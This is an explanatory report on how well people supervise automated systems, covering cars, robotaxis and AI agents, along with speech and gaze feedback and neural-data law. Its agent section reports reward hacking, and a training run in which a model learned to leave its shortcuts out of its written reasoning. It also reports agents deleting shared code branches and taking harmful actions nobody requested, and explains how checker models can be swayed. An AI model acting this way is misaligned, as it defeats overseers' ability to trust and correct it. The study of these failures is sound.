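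Cameras and wheel sensors can make up for some of each other's weaknesses, but many cars do not use both well. None of the 14 systems rated in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* met all of IIHS's driver-monitoring requirements. Ford's came closest but could not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. BMW's did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, and Mercedes-Benz's had no driver-facing camera.

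### Do the rules work?

Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new vehicles to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. The rule is too recent to show an effect on crashes. The United States has no equivalent standard, but the NTSB has recommended one that would cover repeated short glances and phones held in the line of sight.

US crash reports are a poor basis for comparing monitoring systems because they reflect how companies detect crashes as well as how often crashes happen. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of incidents involving partial automation, about 85% of the total, while Ford submitted 35. Tesla's cars transmit data that reveal many crashes, but Ford learned of the two fatal crashes involving its cars from a message board and an NTSB inquiry.

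Driver-assistance systems other than Ford's have also been involved in crashes into stopped vehicles. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the US road-safety regulator began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, in September 2026 after five such crashes killed three people and injured 11. An open investigation does not establish what caused the crashes.

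Drivers may stay more involved if they can steer alongside the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that people used to such systems are more willing to put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than people whose automation switches off when they steer. This finding is about willingness, which is weaker evidence than behaviour on the road.

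### Asking a remote assistant

A driverless taxi has no driver to warn. When its software can't reliably determine how to proceed, the car contacts a remote assistant, who looks at video from the car and answers a question or suggests what to do. The car normally continues to steer and brake itself. Many of these cars are designed to pull over and wait if they lose the connection.

Answering a car's request for help is easier for a remote assistant than taking over suddenly, because the car can often stop until the answer arrives. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand an unfamiliar scene through a camera.

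Waymo reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles providing more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for about 43 vehicles. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each ride can receive at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time on average. This figure does not show how often the cars request help.

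For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US companies how often their cars need help, and all refused to say. The companies that reported average one-way delays put them between about 100 and 300 milliseconds. Waymo's averages were 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels nearly 7 metres. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

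Such delays matter most when a person steers remotely. Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 mph. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Markey its staff had never driven its cars remotely. Some staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training.

For a stopped car, a wrong answer from a human assistant is a bigger danger than a quarter-second delay. An NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The companies say their cars can reject unsafe advice, but having final authority over the steering did not protect this car from the assistant's mistake.

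### When most alarms are false

A more sensitive alarm catches more problems, but people may also learn to ignore it. Suppose a driver needs to take over in 10 of every 10,000 minutes, and a designer can choose between two alarm settings.

| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real problems it detects | 99% | 90% |
| Share of other minutes with a false alarm | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real alarms | 9.9 | 9.0 |
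| False alarms | 99.9 | 10.0 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 47% |

The sensitive alarm would be better if drivers always responded. But suppose they respond in time to 50% of its warnings and 90% of the strict alarm's. They would then handle about 5 of the 10 problems with the sensitive alarm and 8 with the strict one. The sensitive alarm would be better only if drivers responded in time to more than 82% of its warnings.

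These response rates are invented, and the experiment by Chu and colleagues cannot provide real ones because every request in it was valid. Adding vibration or sound makes real alarms harder to miss but does not make the alarm more accurate. It also makes false alarms more annoying, and drivers may switch off an alarm that annoys them.

### Beyond driving

The findings on channels should apply to other systems whose supervisors may be looking elsewhere, such as a group of robots overseen by one warehouse worker. A message on a screen is a poor way to warn of an urgent problem in that setting. Complacency and false alarms are also likely to matter wherever failures are rare.

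Takeover times for driving do not apply to phone calls. A driver already knows how to brake and steer, and can usually see the hazard. Someone taking over a call from a voice assistant first has to find out what the caller wants and what the assistant has promised, so two seconds might be enough to press a button but not to say anything useful.

Unlike a car at 70 mph, many AI systems can also pause safely. The remote assistant is a better model for overseeing these systems than the driver, and software agents that wait for a person's approval already work similarly. Where pausing is dangerous, designers need to measure takeovers in the actual task. They could introduce rare, unannounced faults into long simulated sessions, include some false alarms, and record how quickly the person acts and whether that first action is correct.

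## How well can people supervise AI agents through approval requests, logs and written reasoning?

The supervisor of a software agent usually sees only text, whereas a driver can look up and see the hazard. An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running commands or sending messages. Its supervisor may get a request to approve the next action, a log of past actions, a summary of the result, or the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, known as its chain of thought (CoT).

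### Four views of one deletion

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

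| View | What it might show here | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Approval request | The delete command, before it runs | What the command will affect |
| Log | The search, the pattern and the deletion, in order | The one step that matters, among hundreds of others |
| Summary | "Old branches removed" | That the branches were on the shared server |
| Written reasoning | An assumption that the user meant the shared branches | Anything that affected the choice but that the model did not write down |

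An approval request makes the agent wait for an answer. The other views prevent damage only if someone is watching at the time.

Seeing the exact command may not tell a supervisor what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine although the script could contain anything. Among 290 incident reports, the study found 31 in which an uninformative request contributed and 80 in which the user had approved everything in advance. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how often approval requests work.

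### How often people approve, interrupt or look away

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article from the company put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

Experienced users seem to check an agent's work less beforehand and step in more often while it is running. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

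That reading has two weaknesses. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, and interruptions are not always a form of oversight. About a third of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Software practitioners differ in how closely they supervise agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of survey respondents let agents run with little monitoring, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. One interviewee paid less attention as approval requests became familiar, and another became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

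Many users no longer see most of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The user is involved mainly when the agent requests permission after a block or is repeatedly blocked.

### Does 97% approval mean that nobody is reading?

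A careful reviewer would have a high approval rate if most requests were harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses 9 of the dangerous requests and 21 harmless ones they don't want would approve 97% of the total, the same share as a careless reviewer who refuses 1 dangerous request and 29 harmless ones.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do refuse some kinds of request. A plan may be easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language. Plans also leave more room for differences of taste, and many of the rejected ones were probably safe.

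Researchers can tell the two reviewers apart by planting dangerous requests and counting how many each one refuses. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, not from the same people as they tired.

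Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so adding their checks to auto mode would have raised the total in this test only slightly, to 943.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary work. The testers had none of their own files at risk and may have wanted to finish quickly, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people for approval every few steps is unsafe but would like more independent confirmation of the security results from Anthropic, which sells the product that did better.

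Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The comparison also depends on how carefully the person would otherwise have checked. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, an earlier version of auto mode missed 17%. The company called this a clear improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

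### Checking logs and finished work

Reading a log afterwards avoids constant interruptions, but the log may be long. Half of all turns in Claude Code take less than about 45 seconds, but in January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People using the existing display, which shows a long list of steps with summaries in between, missed small errors that had large effects. A new design reduced the time people spent finding errors, though that doesn't necessarily mean they found more of them.

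Checking only the finished product can also fail, because a wrong result can look right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded what 36 people did, where they looked and how confident they felt as they worked on programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that did not show. People often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. A clearer display would mainly help the last group, because the others needed to run a different test.

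Developers often rely on tests instead of reading the code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. This saves time, but a test catches only the kind of error it was written to find. If the agent also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests, which makes a passing result weaker evidence than it seems.

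Dhanorkar also found that developers begin overseeing an agent before it starts a task, by setting limits and planning the work with it. They then watch it live and review the result. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that the planning stage may be a good time to ask for a person's attention.

### What written reasoning adds

An agent's written reasoning may show why it took the actions recorded in its log. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models sometimes wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a coding task. Such cheating is usually called reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

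People rarely read all of an agent's written reasoning. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that following the reasoning too closely defeats the purpose of using an agent. Companies therefore have another model read it and flag suspicious passages. OpenAI also suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the reasoning before users see it, because the raw text may break content rules. Users may therefore see a summary that omits parts of the agent's reasoning.

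Reasoning can also make a bad action look justified. In Anthropic's auto mode, the model that checks actions receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not persuade the checker to approve a bad action. When the explanations and the results of earlier commands were both included, the checker was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Human reviewers might be swayed in the same way, but the test did not include any.

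Checking an agent's actions catches different problems from checking its written reasoning. A reviewer can see that a delete command is dangerous without reading the reasoning, but may need the reasoning to recognize that a harmless-looking command has a worrying purpose.

### When training taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

A model's written reasoning helps a supervisor only while the model keeps writing down what it is doing, and training can change that. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning.

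The run was small and separate from any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from grading, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that exposing the reasoning to grading caused the change.

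If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| **Total** | **100** | **126** |

By this estimate, openly mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones quadrupled. Hacking terms fell by 61%, so someone who judged progress by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

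Suppose, for example, that an honest attempt earns 0.6 points on average, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.5. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 0.5, slightly less than honest work, as the designer intended, but one it doesn't mention still earns 1. Because training strengthens whatever scored well, the model can learn to leave shortcuts unmentioned without any plan to deceive.

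The supervisor then learns less from reasoning that mentions no hack. Suppose a model hacks 10% of its tasks and never mentions a hack that did not happen. If it leaves 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned, 1.2% of the attempts with no mention of a hack still contain one. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, that share rises to 3.9%. OpenAI's thumbs ratings had a similar weakness in the GPT-4o episode, where approval was part of both the training signal and the check before release.

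Google avoids training directly against its monitors, according to a policy quoted in the review *Gemini 4 Argon*, but it uses their findings to fix its training environments. For example, if a monitor shows that a model can pass a coding task by editing the tests, engineers can lock the tests. This removes the reward for cheating without teaching the model to change how it writes about cheating.

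### How much harm does an accident do?

Other companies have also graded written reasoning by accident, with less clear effects. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the affected models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

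*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. One commenter argued that the reasoning should have made no difference because the affected tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, reward only the result. Another replied that a grading model would naturally mark down an attempt if it could read a stated intention to cheat.

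The Google result therefore shows that training on reasoning can have this effect, but not that it occurs whenever a grader sees the reasoning. The effect probably depends on how often the grader sees the reasoning and how much the reasoning changes the grade.

### Reviewing fewer cases over time

When people can't review every decision indefinitely, they can start with full review and loosen it in stages. Suppose an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

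Approval can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, while later review can only correct it. Checking only a sample misses most individual errors but can reveal that the system has a problem.

If errors are independent and each case has a probability p of containing one, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate | 20 cases | 100 cases | 500 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
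|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18.2% | 63.4% | 99.3% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 29,956 |

Reviewing 500 patients is therefore enough to expose a common error but will probably miss one that affects 1 patient in 1,000. If reviewers find no errors in 500 cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.6%. With 100 cases, they can only be 95% confident that it is below about 3%.

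The weekly stage is slow at finding rare problems. If the physician checked 20 cases a week, it would take about five and a half weeks on average to find an error that occurs in 1 of every 100 prescriptions, and about a year to find one that occurs in 1 of every 1,000. Checking riskier cases first would find errors sooner. If half of all errors fell in an identifiable tenth of the cases, choosing the 20 cases from that tenth would raise the weekly chance of finding a 1-in-100 error from 18% to 64%.

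These figures apply only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who recognises only half needs about twice as many cases. An update to the AI system can introduce new errors, so reviews of the old version provide little evidence about the new one.

The same arithmetic applies to checking how a model was trained. The essay on Anthropic's accident suggests that looking at 100 random training samples would probably have caught the error, which affected 8% of episodes. By the formula, the chance is above 99.9%. An earlier error at the company affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected episode.

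### What the EU's oversight rule asks for

From 2 December 2027, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee, override and stop the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. This would cover an agent that screens job applicants, but generally not an ordinary coding agent.

The article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. An approve button lets someone override an agent, but their oversight would be hard to call effective if they refuse only 14% of dangerous requests. Before the rule takes effect, companies could measure the share of errors overseers catch by planting harmless but realistic ones in their normal work at different times of day.

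## Whom does each channel leave out, and what does it reveal about them?

An approval request only works for someone who can read the screen and press the button. Similarly, speech software has to recognise the person's words, an eye tracker has to detect their eyes, and a robot's arm has to be within their reach. People who don't meet these conditions contribute less to training and oversight. Those who do may reveal more than they intended, because a voice or brain recording also contains information about who they are and how they feel.

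### Speech recognition by accent and impairment

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on speakers in the United States. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers, according to *TRIDENT* (2025), which describes a system for emergency calls in the Caribbean.

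Newer models have not reliably closed such gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish against southern British English) to 26 (Vietnamese-accented against mainstream US English). It shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. These figures are for the worst-served accent in each set, so the gap for most speakers with other accents would be smaller.

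A new model can also be much worse than an older one. Meta built MMS to cover more languages, but on one set of sentences its error rate was 65 points higher than the preceding system's for people whose English is influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language. Developers may not notice such failures, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered accents.

Training a speech recogniser on a particular language can reduce its errors in that language. Whisper Large, an OpenAI recogniser, had an error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois, while a smaller version trained further on Patois reached 30%. *TRIDENT* favours collecting more data over using a larger model, but under the formula it cites, doubling the data cuts errors by about 17%, only slightly more than the 16% or so from doubling the model's size.

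Speech impairments cause similar problems. For people with dysarthria, which weakens control of the speech muscles, error rates often exceed 30% in moderate cases and 60% in severe ones, according to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025). The difference is less clear for cognitive impairment. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites error rates of 23–34% for older adults with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia, and 15–34% for those without.

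### How recognition errors change feedback

Some spoken feedback never reaches the training data, because filters like the one in the Google image-description project discard recordings that the speech recogniser handles badly. Suppose 30% of users have an accent it handles badly, and 80% of them prefer brief answers, compared with 40% of everyone else, so that 52% of all users prefer brief answers. If a filter keeps half of the first group's recordings and 90% of the others', only 48% of the remaining recordings come from users who prefer brief answers, which reverses the majority preference.

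Software can also exclude speakers by misidentifying their language. Whisper identified Midwestern English correctly every time but Malaysian-accented English only 61.4% of the time, according to *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026). A project that used Whisper to keep only English recordings would lose many of the Malaysian speakers.

Other feedback is recorded with the wrong meaning. If the speech recogniser misses the "not" in "not better", it reverses the verdict. If it reverses 20% of the verdicts from a group in which 80% prefer brevity, the share who appear to prefer brevity falls to 68%. An algorithm that fits β separately for this group would rate its members as less reliable, although the software made the errors.

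Transcription can also remove hesitation. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites findings that Whisper transcribes only 56% of disfluent words correctly, and that second-language learners use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers. "Um, yes, I suppose" may therefore reach the reward model as a firm yes.

The danger for oversight is that a speech recogniser will miss a command. *TRIDENT* draws on research into people returning to their dialect under mental strain, so a recogniser may do worst when someone urgently needs to stop a machine. A voice-controlled system should therefore also have a stop button.

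### Glasses, webcams and robot arms

Webcam eye tracking works less well for people who wear glasses. In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) tested their company's tracker, Chiasm, on 505 people using their own computers. The table shows the average distance between where people were supposed to look and where the tracker placed their gaze.

| Test | With glasses | Without glasses |
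|---|---|---|
| Just after calibration | 2.90 cm | 2.36 cm |
| A second test with still targets | 4.06 cm | 3.11 cm |
| After a game that encouraged head movement | 4.95 cm | 3.73 cm |

With an error of 3 cm, software can still tell which of two wide columns someone is reading, but not which line. Errors were also larger for people whose eyes were less open, by about 1.6 cm across the range in the study. Age and region made no reliable difference, although only 22 participants lived in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia.

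The true effect of glasses on who takes part may be larger. Only 42 participants wore them, and the dataset used for the published results of FAZE, a rival method, excluded people with glasses. Equipment matters too. The Chiasm study excluded phones and tablets, and *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026) identifies the combination of operating system, browser and hardware as the main source of differences in online eye tracking.

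Eye tracking can exclude people with some eye conditions. Someone with nystagmus, which makes the eyes move involuntarily, may be unable to hold the steady gaze that calibration requires. A blind person using a screen reader produces no useful gaze data and often no mouse-movement data.

Guiding a robot by hand requires strength and reach. A tremor would enter the recordings, as a joystick's jerks do, and software that smooths it out could also remove deliberate quick movements. Other devices avoid some of these demands. In 2024, Padmanabha and colleagues reported a seven-day trial in which a person with quadriplegia steered a mobile robot at home with a head-worn motion sensor. The trial tested control of the robot but did not test whether recordings made this way would train a good policy.

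### Access for people who cannot type

Voice control helps many people who cannot use their hands, but ALS and Parkinson's disease often affect speech as well. Speech recognition is therefore least accurate for some of the people who most need an alternative to typing.

Some people who cannot use a keyboard can type with their gaze instead. In a 2009 study by Majaranta, Ahola and Špakov, novices typed by looking at letters on a screen, and their speed rose from 6.9 words per minute in the first session to 19.9 in the tenth. That is slower than ordinary typing but fast enough to explain what is wrong with an answer.

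Brain implants can be faster. Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that a man with ALS used implanted electrodes to turn attempted speech into text, with 97.5% of words correct from a 125,000-word vocabulary. He conversed at about 32 words per minute. The result comes from one person, and the implant required brain surgery, but it let him give feedback in full sentences.

EEG needs no surgery but so far conveys much less information. In the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the decoder was most accurate one to two seconds before the button press and less accurate closer to it. This suggests that it detected a judgment and not just preparation to move a finger. That is encouraging for people who cannot move, although the study relied on the press for timing.

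### What a signal reveals

| Signal | Demonstrated in studies | Still speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Recognising a speaker, detecting acted distress, and helping to classify dementia | Diagnosing someone from a few spoken ratings |
| Gaze and mouse | Predicting which of two answers a person prefers, with 60.7% accuracy | Reliably inferring private interests from ordinary reading |
| EEG | Decoding satisfaction with an image, with 80.7% accuracy, and estimating workload in two people | Reading open-ended thoughts |

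A speaker's identity is the easiest of these to infer. In 2020, the speaker-recognition system ECAPA-TDNN reached an error rate of 0.87% on celebrity interview clips when set to make false matches and false rejections at equal rates. Removing the speaker's name from a recording therefore doesn't make it anonymous.

Deleting the audio may not remove all the health information. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* cites work in which models did better with automatic transcripts than with error-free ones, because the recognition errors were informative. But such results may still be a poor basis for judging individuals. If 1% of annotators had dementia and a test were right for 80% of people with it and 80% of people without it, only about 4% of those it flagged would have dementia.

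The case for gaze is weaker because the predictions concern answers that people had agreed to compare, not hidden interests. Zhang and colleagues say that decoding open-ended thoughts from neural data is not yet reliable enough for practical use. Victory (2025) says in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* that no mind-reading technology exists, but that heart rate, breathing and speech can reveal as much about emotion as a recording from the nervous system.

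### The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Guidelines from the European Commission limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which they define broadly enough to include voice, typing rhythm, eye tracking and EEG. They also extend the ban to contractors and job applicants, and count satisfaction as an emotion. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* points out.

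A company that used EEG or facial expressions to infer its annotators' satisfaction would therefore probably break the law. It could still collect their clicks or analyse the sentiment of their written comments, because text is not biometric data. The Act exempts systems used solely for scientific research, so a university experiment may be exempt.

Gaze is harder to classify. The guidelines allow an exam system to track where students look but not to infer their interest. Predicting from gaze which answer an annotator prefers falls somewhere between the two. An error-related potential (ErrP) is also hard to classify, because noticing an error is not obviously an emotion.

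The EU AI Act generally prohibits inferring boredom at work, but the ban does not cover a camera that detects tiredness, which counts as a physical state. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* warns that physical states and emotions can look alike, which would make the distinction hard to apply to an annotator who has stopped concentrating. It also says the law is unclear about whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function.

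Ordinary users have less protection than employees and students. A call centre may use AI to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. The customer system is still high-risk, must meet transparency requirements, and is subject to other laws, including data protection. The guidelines allow a language-learning app to infer emotions when people use it on their own, but not when a school requires it. By the same reasoning, a voice assistant that detects frustration could be legal at home but illegal in an office.

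### US state laws and UNESCO's recommendation

Six US states have passed laws on neural data, of which four are in force.

| State | Starts | Scope or main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Covers neural data only when used for identification |
| California | January 2025 | Lets people limit the use of their neural data, but excludes data inferred from non-neural information |
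| Montana | October 2025 | Excludes pupil dilation, movement and breathing, and may apply only to companies that handle genetic data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Covers only the central nervous system |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Requires opt-in consent and protects inferences that reveal sensitive information |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Requires consent and a use that is reasonably necessary for the original purpose |

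These definitions fit data from an EEG headset much better than data from a webcam. Feedback based on a person's face, gaze or mouse movements may fall outside them even when it reveals the same reaction. Delaware's rule on inferences could cover more of this feedback, as Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) explains. That law also narrows an existing exclusion for employee data. Where state laws keep such exclusions, they protect a chatbot's users more than its paid annotators, while the EU's ban protects the annotators more.

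UNESCO's recommendation, adopted in November 2025, is broader but not legally binding. According to a summary by three national commissions for UNESCO, it covers eye tracking, heart-rate variability and skin conductance when they can reveal mental states. Under the recommendation, employers should get each worker's opt-in, let workers opt out at any time and make joint decisions with them before introducing the technology.

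### Is consent enough for an involuntary signal?

People can choose whether to click on an answer, but someone who puts on an EEG headset agrees to a whole session and can't withhold individual reactions. They also can't know what future software will find in the recording. In The Colorado Sun (2025), a sponsor of Colorado's law asked what a company could read in five years from data it collects today.

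The case for relying on consent is strongest when the person benefits directly and can easily stop. A user with ALS might reasonably accept some loss of privacy to control a computer, and a ban would take that choice away. An annotator whose pay depends on wearing a headset is less free to refuse. This imbalance of power is one reason for the EU's ban, which has no general exception for consent.

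Vermont's law takes a middle position by limiting what a company can do after a person agrees. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) says that a company could plausibly argue that using neural data to improve the product someone signed up for is reasonably necessary. Using it to train another company's model would be much harder to justify. It is unclear whether a company could get around the limit by listing many purposes at the start.

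Consent would mean more if annotators could earn the same pay by clicking instead, and if people could review a decoded verdict before the system stored it. The company could then delete the raw recording. Reviewing every verdict would make implicit feedback much less convenient, but people could check a sample or delete a whole session.

Privacy protections can make exclusion harder to detect. Developers can't tell whether a system misreads people with a particular accent or disability unless they know which contributors have it. They can avoid collecting that information from every user by testing the system with a small group of paid volunteers who agree to share it.
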